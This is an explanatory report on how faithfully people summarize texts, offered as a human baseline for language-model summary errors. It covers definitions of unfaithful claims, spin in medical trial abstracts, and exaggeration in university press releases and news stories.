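# Human Summarizers as a Baseline for Judging Model Faithfulness

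## What does it mean for a summary to be faithful?

A summary restates a longer text in fewer words, usually for someone who won't read the original. It is faithful when the original supports every claim in it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarize huge numbers of news stories, research papers and patient records, and researchers have spent years counting how often these summaries contain unsupported claims. People make such errors too, and their error rate on the same task, under stated conditions, is the human baseline.

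A model's error rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Vectara, a company that sells software for catching unsupported text, runs a leaderboard on which models summarize more than 7,700 articles and a detection program flags the summaries it scores as unfaithful. When Vectara relaunched the leaderboard, the program flagged 13.6% of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model. Newer models have since replaced both. A rate of 13.6% would be poor if careful people working from the same articles made errors in 2% of their summaries, but good if they made errors in 20%. Vectara's announcement gives no rate for people, so readers can rank the models but can't judge whether any of them did well.

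### Adding, inflating and dropping

A summary is faithful if its source supports its claims, and factual if those claims are true, regardless of what the source contains. A faithful summary of a false article is therefore false, and a summary whose claims are all true is still unfaithful if half of them aren't in the source.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness from factuality, but notes that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms mean the same thing. The popular term "hallucination" is even looser. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found many conflicts between human annotators and models, and among the adjudicators who reviewed those conflicts, and attributes them partly to the lack of an accepted definition.

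An invented example helps here. Suppose the whole source is this:

> Researchers gave 120 adults who slept badly either a magnesium tablet or a dummy tablet every evening for eight weeks. On average, the magnesium group reported falling asleep nine minutes sooner than the other group. Both groups woke equally often during the night.

| One-sentence summary | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bad sleepers who took magnesium reported falling asleep nine minutes sooner on average than those on a dummy tablet, but woke just as often. | Faithful |
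| Bad sleepers who took magnesium woke less often than those on a dummy tablet. | Contradicts the source |
| Bad sleepers who took magnesium, a mineral found in spinach, reported falling asleep nine minutes sooner on average but woke just as often. | Adds a true fact |
| Bad sleepers who took magnesium, a vitamin found in spinach, reported falling asleep nine minutes sooner on average but woke just as often. | Adds a falsehood |
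| Magnesium tablets give bad sleepers a better night. | Inflates the result |
| Bad sleepers who took magnesium reported falling asleep nine minutes sooner on average than those on a dummy tablet. | Drops a result that matters |

An unsupported claim is a statement that a reader can neither find in the source nor infer from it. The spinach sentences each contain one. So does the sentence about a better night, though less obviously, because it starts from a real result. It is an example of inflation, which means restating a claim as stronger, broader or more certain than it is in the source. It turns nine self-reported minutes in one trial into a better night for bad sleepers in general. Making a claim weaker, narrower or less certain is usually harmless. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) instruct models that judge summaries to allow a sentence that is weaker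 or less certain than the document, but to consider calling it fabricated if any part of it is stronger.

Dropping is harder to classify. Every summary leaves things out, and the source supports everything in the table's last sentence, so that sentence is faithful by the definition above. It is also misleading, because a reader would conclude that magnesium simply worked. A misleading omission leaves out a limit, caveat or result whose absence changes what a reader would conclude. If night waking was the outcome the researchers had set out to change, the sentence would also be spin, which is reporting that makes a study look more favorable than it is, especially when the main result was not statistically significant (the difference was too small to rule out chance).

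Some researchers count omissions as failures of faithfulness. In *AraHalluEval* (2025), a test of Arabic-language models, a summary earns the top faithfulness score only if it has no factual errors and no omissions. Others count omissions separately, and sometimes find that they are the most common problem. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 100 emergency visits. Reviewers found that 10% of the summaries contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented information, and 47% left out clinically relevant information. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), most of the model-written summaries of videos left out even the central event.

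An omission is usually an error only if the missing item was important, and people disagree a surprising amount about what is important. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had five people summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged between 16 and 17 sentences, but on average only 0.63 sentences per article were marked by three or more of the five people. When the summaries had to answer three set questions, that average rose to only 1.39. This report therefore treats omission separately from faithfulness, as a second way a summary can mislead.

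### Intrinsic errors and extrinsic additions

The standard categories for unsupported claims come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Intrinsic errors misuse information from the source, while extrinsic additions bring in information the source doesn't contain. Paraphrases and sound inferences count as neither.

Their running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One model called Khan the "former London mayor". Khan and the mayoralty are both in the article, but the model combined them wrongly, so the error is intrinsic. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". This error is extrinsic because the name Nigel isn't in the article. The journalist's summary also made an extrinsic addition by dating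 the election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article.

So an extrinsic hallucination isn't necessarily false, and neither is an intrinsic one. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. If a journalist summarizing it writes "President Obama", they count the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true. The intrinsic label fits this case badly. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter logic, in which the reference text contradicts a typical intrinsic claim but neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. "President Obama" would then be extrinsic. Whether a claim is true is a separate question from where it came from, and that distinction matters more than the exact border between the two labels.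 *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies it to names and other entities, splitting those that a reader can't infer from the source into factual and non-factual ones.

Maynez and colleagues wrote that the research community had no consensus on whether a true addition should count as an error. They considered background knowledge acceptable if it makes for a better summary and the result is factual. They argued that people summarize in their own words and naturally draw on what they know; a good match report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game.

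Vectara, by contrast, tells every model to use only the passage, without making inferences or drawing on internal knowledge. This rule is safer for readers who rely on the summary in place of the document, because they can't tell which parts came from elsewhere. It is also safer when the writer's additions are unreliable, as in the 2020 study, where over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were wrong. Allowing outside additions makes sense when the writer is mostly right. That may favor a specialist journalist over an early neural network, but it depends on their track records, and models' track records have changed a great deal since 2020.

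True additions are common enough for the dispute to matter in practice. Ding and colleagues put them in a separate class, for sentences supported by the document combined with outside knowledge but not by the document alone. In one of their cases, the article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows golf would recognize this as a paraphrase rather than an invention. Of the 2,044 model-written sentences they labeled, about 9% fell into this class and about 15% were plainly unfaithful. The error rate is therefore about 15% if true additions count as faithful and about 24% if they don't.

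### Two ways to check

In practice, the decision depends on what evidence a judge (a person or program that rules on faithfulness) may use. In a source-only check, the judge compares each claim only with the source document. In an external check, the judge may also use outside evidence, such as web pages. The sentence about magnesium, "a mineral found in spinach", fails the source-only check because the source has nothing about minerals or spinach, but it passes the external check because any encyclopedia will confirm it. The "vitamin" version fails both checks.

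Valjakka and colleagues put the difference in symbols. They were writing about short answers to questions, compared with reference answers, but the logic carries over to summaries. Let D be the source and c a claim in the summary, and write D ⊨ c when D gives enough evidence for c. Then:

- the summary fails on faithfulness if it contains any c for which D ⊭ c;
- the summary fails on factual correctness if it contains any c for which D ⊨ ¬c (the source contradicts it), or any c that is a specific factual claim and untrue.

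The two criteria give the same result for a correct statement, a contradiction and a false added detail. They differ on a true added detail, which is factually correct but not faithful.

The clause about contradiction matters because a summary can misreport its source and still match outside evidence. Suppose another trial had found that magnesium reduces night waking. A judge with web access might then find support for the second sentence in the table, although it reports this trial's result backwards. Maynez and colleagues guarded against this by telling their annotators that a summary which contradicts its document is not factual, whatever other evidence they find. Inflation is harder to catch, since the source may not quite contradict "a better night", and a judge could find a web page that agrees with it. An external check is good at accepting background knowledge added in good faith,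 but it can also accept a claim that overstates the source and happens to be true.

The choice of evidence can reverse a comparison between people and models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) scored human and model summaries against the source alone, and then against the source plus web pages. On research papers rewritten as news for general readers, the human texts scored below those of all five models when only the paper counted as evidence, but recovered when web pages counted too. The models' prompt for this material invited them to explain technical terms, while the prompts for the study's other four kinds of text forbade outside information. It seems unfair to ask a writer to explain terms and then lower the score because the explanations aren't in the source.

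### One bad claim, and the effect of length

Under the usual rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe this as taking the minimum score. If the source supports two of a summary's three sentences, the average score is 0.67 but the minimum is 0, so the summary fails. Most benchmarks assume this rule, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that human judges always apply it.

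The strict rule ties the failure rate to length. Suppose that 3% of a writer's claims are unsupported and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely. The share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim is then

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims in each summary. For three claims that comes to about 9%. For ten claims it is about 26%. The writer is exactly as careful in both cases, and the failure rate has tripled.

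Summary length differs by about this much across real benchmarks. In the four that Zhang and colleagues used, the average summary ranged from 2.1 to 8.5 sentences. If 3% of sentences were unsupported in each benchmark, roughly 6% of summaries would fail in the benchmark with the shortest summaries and 23% in the one with the longest.

Confusing claim-level rates with summary-level rates is even more misleading. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers in its search results, lacks support in the cited sources. This is a claim-level rate (the share of single claims that are unsupported), while Vectara's 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro is a summary-level rate (the share of summaries that fail), so the two are not equivalent even though the numbers are close. If one in nine claims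 were unsupported, about 69% of ten-claim summaries would fail. Conversely, if Gemini's summaries held ten claims each, a 13.6% failure rate would mean that only about 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. The tasks also differ, so these figures do not rank the two systems.

The evidence so far suggests that the assumption of independence is fairly safe for models. Ding and colleagues found only weak dependence between one sentence being unfaithful and the next being unfaithful. People may be different. Someone who misunderstands a paper in the first paragraph could easily carry the mistake through to the end, and when errors cluster, fewer summaries fail than the formula predicts. Either way, a fair comparison between people and models needs summaries of similar length, scored in the same unit. Vectara caps summaries at a fifth of the original's length and publishes each model's average length,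 but only as context, so a model that writes less still has fewer chances to fail.

### Who the human summarizers are

"Human" covers several kinds of writer, and most of them never set out to do what a benchmark asks of a model.

Researchers write a paper's abstract for other researchers, who use it to decide whether to read on. Authors know far more about the study than the paper contains, and they want the study to look important. A press officer at a university or journal writes for journalists and wants coverage for the institution. A journalist writes for the general public and needs a story that people will finish, which often means adding background.

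Many reference summaries, the human-written model answers supplied with a dataset, began as journalism with some other purpose. The BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied are the opening sentences of news articles. They were written to introduce the story, and they often contain true facts missing from the text that follows. Kryściński and colleagues describe the summaries in a widely used collection from CNN and the Daily Mail as highlights by the articles' own writers. Library scientists wrote the New York Times abstracts in another collection.

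Clinicians write for the next clinician, who may act on the summary within the hour, so a missing allergy can do more harm than a stray addition. Like authors, they often know things that are not in the record, because they saw the patient.

Writers whom researchers pay to summarize a given text come closest to the model's position, because they have no stake in the text and no readers except the people running the study. Liu and colleagues recruited 81 such writers online, gave them the same detailed prompt as the models and up to two hours per text, and banned AI tools. But the writers could consult Wikipedia, academic papers and books to understand the material, so even they were not limited to the source.

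## How often do abstracts misreport the papers they summarize?

Researchers ought to be the best summarizers of their own papers. They ran the study and wrote the text, and editors and peer reviewers read the abstract before publication. They also have good reason to be careful, since many readers read only the abstract. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* (Balogun, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 63% of internal medicine physicians said they mainly read a paper's abstract. Developers also use abstracts as target summaries when they train summarizers on scientific papers.

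If people can summarize without error anywhere, it should be here. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine and psychology, and it isn't flattering.

### Figures that don't match the paper

Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, took 44 articles from each of six general medical journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An examiner checked every figure and other piece of information in each abstract against the body of the article, including the tables. They classed an abstract as deficient if it contained anything that differed from the body or was missing from it. Proper rounding didn't count as a difference.

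The share of deficient abstracts ranged from 18% in the best journal to 68% in the worst, and was 39% (104 of 264) across all six. With only 44 articles per journal, each journal's rate is a rough estimate (the 68% could plausibly be anything from 54% to 82%), but chance alone is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

This was effectively a source-only check. Of the 264 abstracts, 75 (28%) contained information that conflicted with the body, which is roughly an intrinsic error. Extrinsic additions, meaning information absent from the body, appeared in 54 abstracts (20%), and 25 abstracts had both faults. Some of the additions may well have been correct, since authors could easily put a figure in the abstract and forget to include it in the body.

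Many of the faults were trivial. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" when the paper had 44 consecutive patients, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Other faults were more serious, such as an abstract that gave 15-year survival as 48% when the paper gave 58%. Pitkin and colleagues don't report how many faults were serious, which would be the most useful figure.

The error rate for single details must be far lower than the 39% failure rate for whole abstracts. If a typical abstract held 20 checkable details (a guess) and errors were independent, about 2.5% of the details would be wrong or missing from the paper.

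A mismatch also doesn't show which of the two figures is wrong. *Do infographics 'spin' the findings of health and medical research?* (Muller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compared how often infographics and full papers mislead. Its abstract gives an odds ratio of 1.4 (the odds of a fault in infographics divided by the odds in full papers), while the body gives 1.8. The paper found faults in 39 of 119 infographics and 31 of 119 full texts, which works out to 1.4. So the abstract is factually correct and the error is in the body, but the abstract is still deficient under Pitkin's rule because it is unfaithful to the body.

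### Seventeen studies that measured different things

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) covers 17 studies that compared biomedical abstracts with full reports. The median level of inconsistency was 39%. The middle half of the results fell between 14% and 54%, and the full range was 4% to 78%. In the studies that separated major from minor inconsistencies, the median level of major inconsistency was 19%, and the range was 5% to 45%.

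These medians don't separate bad summaries from studies that changed after the abstract was written. Eleven of the 17 studies compared a conference abstract with a paper that came out later, sometimes years later. Researchers often submit a conference abstract while the study is still running. More patients then join, or the team changes its analysis, and the finished paper no longer matches an abstract that may have been accurate when it was written. The 78% figure, for example, is the share of cancer trials in which the number of patients analyzed differed between the conference abstract and the eventual paper. The only factor Li and colleagues found linked to more inconsistency was a longer wait before publication. Delay isn't always an innocent explanation, since authors can also change their outcomes or analyses to get a more favorable result.

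A bigger problem with the 19% is that it comes from four studies of conference abstracts, so it gives no direct information about the abstracts printed at the top of papers. The studies also defined "major" differently. Those in orthopedics and bowel disease counted a change in hypothesis, design, outcome measure, sample size, analysis or result. The one in infectious disease counted any number that changed by 10%, or a result that gained or lost statistical significance. A study of veterinary anesthesia counted only differences in the main results and conclusions and found them in 7% of cases, of which only about half could have affected what a clinician did.

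That leaves six studies that compared abstracts with their own papers. One of them measured spin, which comes next. The other five were:

| Field | Abstracts | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 400 | Information that conflicts with the paper or isn't in it | 13% |
| General medicine (Pitkin and colleagues) | 264 | Information that conflicts with the paper or isn't in it | 39% |
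| Pharmacy | 243 | As above, plus misplaced information and breaches of the journal's instructions | 61% |
| Spine surgery | 40 | As in general medicine, plus leaving out relevant negative results | 75% |
| Diagnostic tests | 126 | Reporting only the best results, or a stronger conclusion than the paper's | 23% |

Rates are higher in studies that count more kinds of faults. But the rates in the psychology and general medicine studies differ threefold, even though both used nearly the same narrow definition. This may be because medical abstracts contain more numbers to get wrong, though none of these figures can confirm that. By this definition, between one in eight and two in five abstracts contain at least one detail that the paper contradicts or lacks.

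### Accurate numbers, misleading abstract

An abstract can get every number right and still mislead. The usual definition of spin comes from Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. It applies to trials whose primary outcome, the measure researchers choose in advance to test the treatment, showed no statistically significant difference. Reporting on such a trial counts as spin if it highlights a benefit of the new treatment or draws attention away from the disappointing result, whatever the motive. A rater therefore doesn't have to decide whether the authors were dishonest or just hopeful.

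Trials single out a primary outcome because they measure many outcomes. If a treatment has no effect and a trial tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one is statistically significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Authors who can choose their main result after seeing the data will therefore usually have a significant one to report.

Take the invented magnesium trial from the previous section, and suppose that the researchers had named night waking as their primary outcome. The paper contains these results:

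> Participants woke 2.1 times a night with magnesium and 2.2 times with the dummy tablet (difference 0.1; 95% confidence interval from 0.5 fewer to 0.3 more; p = 0.62). They fell asleep nine minutes sooner with magnesium (p = 0.03); time to fall asleep was one of eleven secondary outcomes. The 31 participants over 65 woke 0.7 fewer times a night with magnesium (p = 0.04).

The abstract ends like this:

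> Magnesium significantly shortened the time taken to fall asleep, and night waking showed a favorable trend. In older adults, magnesium significantly reduced night waking. Magnesium is an effective option for adults who sleep badly.

The abstract leads with a secondary outcome, describes a result with a p-value of 0.62 as a trend, singles out the one age group in which the treatment seemed to work, and then recommends magnesium tablets to everyone. Most of the individual statements trace to a real result. An accurate version would be: "The trial did not show that magnesium reduces night waking. People taking it fell asleep nine minutes sooner, a secondary finding that needs confirmation."

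Another common strategy is to claim that two treatments work equally well because a trial found no significant difference between them. The researchers might have done this if they had tested magnesium against a sleeping pill. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so not finding one is poor evidence that the treatments are equal.

The kinds of spin found in abstracts differ by field. In cardiology, Roberts's *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* found 16 abstracts with spin in the conclusion, of which four claimed a benefit based on a secondary outcome and four made an unjustified claim of equivalence. In allergy and immunology, *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) counted 84 instances of spin, of which 31 relied on a favorable secondary outcome. In trials for myeloma, a blood cancer, the most common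 form of spin is hopeful wording, which *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found in 20 of 71 trials, often as an "encouraging" result or a "trend toward improvement".

### How common is spin?

Several teams have applied Boutron's definition or a similar one. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison, Roberts and colleagues) covered trials from 2012 to 2017. *A cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials* (2024) examined written and visual abstracts from six medical fields. The counts below are for written abstracts, and some include the title.

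| Study | Trials | Abstracts with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues | All fields, December 2006 | 49 of 72 (68%) |
| Jellison and colleagues | Psychiatry and psychology | 65 of 116 (56%) |
| *A cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials* | Six medical fields | 56 of 101 (55%) |
| Hamdan and colleagues | Allergy and immunology | 35 of 66 (53%) |
| Roberts | Cardiology | 18 of 66 (27%) |
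| Muller and colleagues | Leading journals that publish infographics | 31 of 119 (26%) |

Chiu and colleagues' systematic review of 35 reports (2017), which Roberts cites, found a median rate of 60.5% for abstracts of this kind. The newer rates are mostly lower, but the samples differ too much to tell whether authors have improved. Muller and colleagues think their low figure partly reflects their choice of journals, which were all in the top fifth of their fields by citations. The journal seems to matter in allergy research, where Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 10 of 12 abstracts from *Frontiers in Immunology* and in just under half of those from two more highly cited journals.

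Every study in the table sampled only trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, because a nonsignificant result gives authors a reason to emphasize more favorable ones. Roberts's 66 abstracts came from 194 cardiology trials with a clearly stated primary outcome. Nobody checked the other 128 for spin. If none of them contained any, the rate across all 194 would be 9%, not 27%.

They probably weren't all free of spin, though. *Low prevalence of spin in conclusions of interventional pediatric orthopedic studies* (Amen, Ahmed Kamel and El-Sobky, 2024) selected 93 studies regardless of whether their results were significant, and found spin in the conclusions of 13 abstracts (14%). The studies were mostly surgical and came from well-regarded journals in one specialty, but 14% is probably closer to the true rate for abstracts in general than any figure in the table. The table does not show that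 half of all medical abstracts contain spin.

Industry funding does not consistently predict spin. In cardiology, Roberts found spin in 8 of 19 industry-funded trials and in none of the 16 publicly funded ones, but neither Jellison and colleagues nor Hamdan and colleagues found a link between spin and industry funding.

Spin studies also look for errors in only one direction. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* examined 120 treatment comparisons from 94 trial reports and found the opposite error, a conclusion that the treatment had no benefit, in 65 of them. Only 3 of the 94 reports referred to uncertainty when drawing their conclusions. In the magnesium example, the confidence interval includes one fewer awakening every two nights, which would matter to some poor sleepers. "Magnesium does not reduce night waking" would therefore claim more certainty than the trial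 provides, a form of inflation that no spin study would count.

### Does the abstract add the spin, or inherit it?

For a human baseline, it matters whether spin begins in the abstract or in the full text. Muller and colleagues examined 119 trials and found spin in 39 infographics (33%), 31 abstracts (26%) and 31 full texts (26%), differences small enough to be due to chance. In the conclusions alone, the rates were 24% for abstracts and 26% for full texts. Boutron and colleagues had found much more spin but a similarly modest gap, with spin in 58% of abstract conclusions and 50% of main-text conclusions.

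The pattern was slightly different in the results sections, where Muller and colleagues found spin in 8% of full texts and 14% of abstracts. That difference could be due to chance. The odds of spin were about twice as high in infographics as in abstracts. Someone who has room for only two results tends to choose the pleasing ones.

Still, most of the spin in conclusions seems to be in the paper already. An author who overrates the treatment in the discussion section will probably overrate it in the abstract as well. A judge who compared the abstract's conclusion with the paper's would find that they agree and pass the abstract as faithful. Only a judge who checked the results would object. A good deal of what these studies count is therefore an accurate summary of the authors' misreading of their own results, not really a summarizing error.

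### Is spin just a matter of opinion?

A skeptic could say that these rates measure how strict the raters were. Roberts, Hamdan and colleagues, and Balogun and colleagues all concede that judging spin is partly subjective.

The standard test of agreement is to have two people rate the same abstracts separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Hamdan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for spin. If each rater flagged about half the abstracts, they disagreed on roughly one in six. Balogun and colleagues report 0.76. Pitkin and colleagues got 0.81 for the much more mechanical job of matching figures, with two examiners agreeing on 38 of 42 abstracts. Spin is somewhat harder to rate than a wrong number.

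Kappa doesn't fully answer the objection, because it only measures agreement between people using the same rules. Balogun's raters practiced on ten abstracts together before they started, and Roberts's watched training videos. A team with different rules could agree just as well and arrive at a very different rate. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* used a checklist that counts failing to mention adverse events as spin, and 144 of the 160 abstracts failed on that item. Even without it, the rate would have been at least 77%, since 123 abstracts presented a nonsignificant primary outcome as a success. Balogun and colleagues found spin in 28 of 54 abstracts of systematic reviews, all of which reported a significant result. Of those 28 abstracts, 27 claimed a benefit despite reporting bias, meaning that the published evidence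 was probably selective. Only two overemphasized favorable results, which is closer to what Boutron had in mind.

Spin in an abstract changes what readers believe. In an experiment that Roberts describes, Boutron and colleagues later gave 300 cancer doctors abstracts from their own field, some with spin and some with it removed. Those who read the spin thought the treatment was more effective. So although the percentage of abstracts counted as having spin depends a lot on the rules, the raters are detecting something that affects readers.

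### What abstracts leave out

Kamel and El-Sobky (2023), in *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, compared 55 papers on children's orthopedics with their abstracts. In 39 of them (71%), the abstract left out criteria that the paper listed for including or excluding patients. In 27 (49%), it left out correlations that the paper reported.

Kamel and El-Sobky call these omissions inconsistencies, which seems harsh. A reader deciding whether a paper is relevant rarely needs the full list of exclusion criteria, and a surgeon about to act on the findings should read the paper anyway. Outright conflicts were much rarer, with patient or disease figures disagreeing in only 6 of the 55. The abstracts look unreliable overall mainly because the study counts dropped details.

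Their own definitions suggest that a better test is whether an omission misleads readers. They call an item essential if its absence would weaken any abstract, such as the type of treatment or a description of the patients, and non-essential if its importance depends on the study, such as a third outcome measure. They found that some of the missing correlations strongly supported the abstract's conclusion and others hardly mattered to it. Leaving out a reason for doubt misleads readers, while leaving out supporting evidence only makes the abstract less persuasive.

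Two of their other findings are more worrying on that test. Twenty-one abstracts (38%) didn't report how long the researchers had followed the patients, and 21 didn't report complications. An operation to straighten a child's leg looks very different if a fifth of the patients needed a second operation, or if the researchers followed them for only six months. One study in Li and colleagues' review also found that 40% of abstracts left out relevant negative findings.

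*A cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials* found that only 75 of 247 visual abstracts (30%) showed the result for the primary outcome, and 88 of 253 (35%) included harms. Written abstracts did only slightly better on some items.

A checklist alone can't show whether an omission from an abstract is misleading, so someone has to read the paper. Leaving out side effects is harmless if there weren't any, but serious if one patient in ten had to stop treatment because of them.

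### Do instructions, formats or checklists help?

There is little evidence that giving authors guidance makes their abstracts more accurate. Pitkin and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which some authors received specific instructions about accuracy while revising their manuscripts, and the instructions made no difference. Hamdan and colleagues cite evidence that reporting requirements and editorial advice haven't stopped authors from using spin.

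Many journals now require structured abstracts, which have separate headings for sections such as methods and results. Several studies have found these more informative and easier to read. Pitkin and colleagues found no sign that they were more accurate, and saw no reason to expect it, because an abstract with more information can contain more errors.

Li and colleagues and Kamel and El-Sobky all want journals to loosen word limits on abstracts. More space should reduce omissions, but longer abstracts would probably also contradict their papers more often. If 2.5% of details are faulty, going from 20 details to 30 raises the share of abstracts with at least one fault from about 40% to 53%. Longer abstracts are likely still better, since omitting a complication usually matters more than miscounting a patient, but none of these studies tested this.

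There is a reporting checklist for abstracts of randomized trials, but Li and colleagues found only sparse evidence about whether such guidelines make abstracts more consistent with their papers. Registering a trial in advance commits researchers to a primary outcome. Muller and colleagues found no significant link between registration and spin in abstracts, although infographics for the same trials had about a fifth of the odds of containing spin if the trial was registered.

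Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journals couldn't rely on authors and that editorial staff should verify each abstract, word by word if necessary. The study of visual abstracts offers a little support for involving someone other than the author. Editors at leading general medical journals produced visual abstracts that were more complete and more accurate than those from specialty journals or from authors. The leading journals also have larger staffs and probably better papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the abstract. But unlike authors, the editors had no personal stake in the treatment having worked.

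## How often do press releases and news stories inflate research findings?

Most people outside a field hear about its research from the news, and journalists often hear about it from a press release that a university or journal wrote to win coverage. At each step, someone summarizes the finding again for less expert readers and may exaggerate it. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from a group at Cardiff University and other teams that used its methods.

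### Comparing releases with papers

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected the 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published, health-related studies. They matched each release with its journal article and any national press stories about it, 668 in all. Coders spent three to four hours on each set of documents. A second coder repeated the work for 27% of the releases and articles and 21% of the stories, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.88.

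A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article in any of three ways. It could give more direct advice, such as telling the public to do something the article only hinted at. It could make a stronger causal claim about a correlational study, in which researchers look for patterns among people without intervening. Or it could apply findings from animals, cells or computer simulations to people when the article didn't.

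Rating the causal claims took the finest judgment. If people who drink more wine get more cancer, the wine may be causing the cancer, but wine drinkers might also smoke more, or illness might lead people to drink. Researchers usually can't separate these explanations with a correlational study. Sumner and colleagues rated the main claim in each document on a seven-point scale. The last five examples below are theirs, and the first two are invented.

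| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. No statement | Scientists study wine and cancer |
| 2. No relation | Drinking wine does not affect cancer risk |
| 3. Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| 4. Ambiguous | Drinking wine linked to cancer risk |
| 5. Conditional causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
| 6. Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk |
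| 7. Causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

Coders took the strongest claim in the journal article's abstract or discussion. For press releases and news stories, they used only the headline and first two sentences, where the main claim nearly always appears. They counted any move up the scale as exaggeration, even from "associated with" to "linked to".

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases | News stories when the release was exaggerated | News stories when it wasn't |
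|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% (85 of 213) | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% (60 of 182) | 81% | 18% |
| Animal-to-human inference | 36% (38 of 105) | 86% | 10% |

The percentages for releases cover only those in which that kind of exaggeration was possible, so the 33%, for example, is a share of the releases about correlational studies. As shares of all 462 releases, the three figures are 18%, 13% and 8%. The paper's abstract gives the total of 462 and the percentages but not the smaller counts, so someone who read only the abstract could easily think that 40% of all the releases contained exaggerated advice.

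### Where exaggerated stories come from

Most of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release, although people tend to blame journalists for hype. For advice, the sample had 172 stories that followed an exaggerated release and 188 that didn't. About 58% of the first group (100 stories) and 17% of the second (32 stories) were exaggerated, so about three quarters of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The counts are approximate because the percentages adjust for several stories sharing one release. The same calculation gives about 71% for causal claims and 86% for animal studies.

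Journalists exaggerated advice 17% of the time even when the press release did not. At that rate, about 29 of the 172 stories based on exaggerated releases would have contained exaggerated advice anyway, which leaves about 71 extra cases. Those are just over half of the 132 stories with exaggerated advice, so it would be wrong to conclude that press releases cause three quarters of the exaggeration.

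Even that half assumes that the release influenced the journalist, and this study is correlational. A journalist might have read the article instead of the release. Some findings are also more likely to be exaggerated than others. If an article strongly implies that wine causes cancer, a press officer and a journalist could each independently say so outright. An enthusiastic scientist could also have overstated the result to both of them.

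Scientists may also be responsible for exaggerated press releases, since they help draft most university releases and normally approve them before they go out. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated.

### Do the results hold up?

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every document. The new study found exaggerated advice in 51% of the relevant releases, exaggerated causal claims in 27%, and exaggerated animal-to-human inference in 21%.

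For causal claims, the link between releases and news was as strong as before, with 82% of stories exaggerated when the release was and 16% when it wasn't. For animal studies the figures were 72% and 9%. The link disappeared for advice, which journalists exaggerated in 49% of stories after an exaggerated release and 60% after other releases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect the definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. They also recorded three levels of advice instead of four, so the rise from 40% to 51% may not mean much.

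Animal-to-human exaggeration fell from 36% to 21%, possibly because most of the universities signed an agreement, in force from May 2014, to mention animal research in relevant press releases. Some researchers and press officers told the Cardiff group that they had previously avoided mentioning animals so as not to reveal where animal laboratories were. If the agreement explains the fall, some of the earlier exaggeration came from leaving out animals for security reasons.

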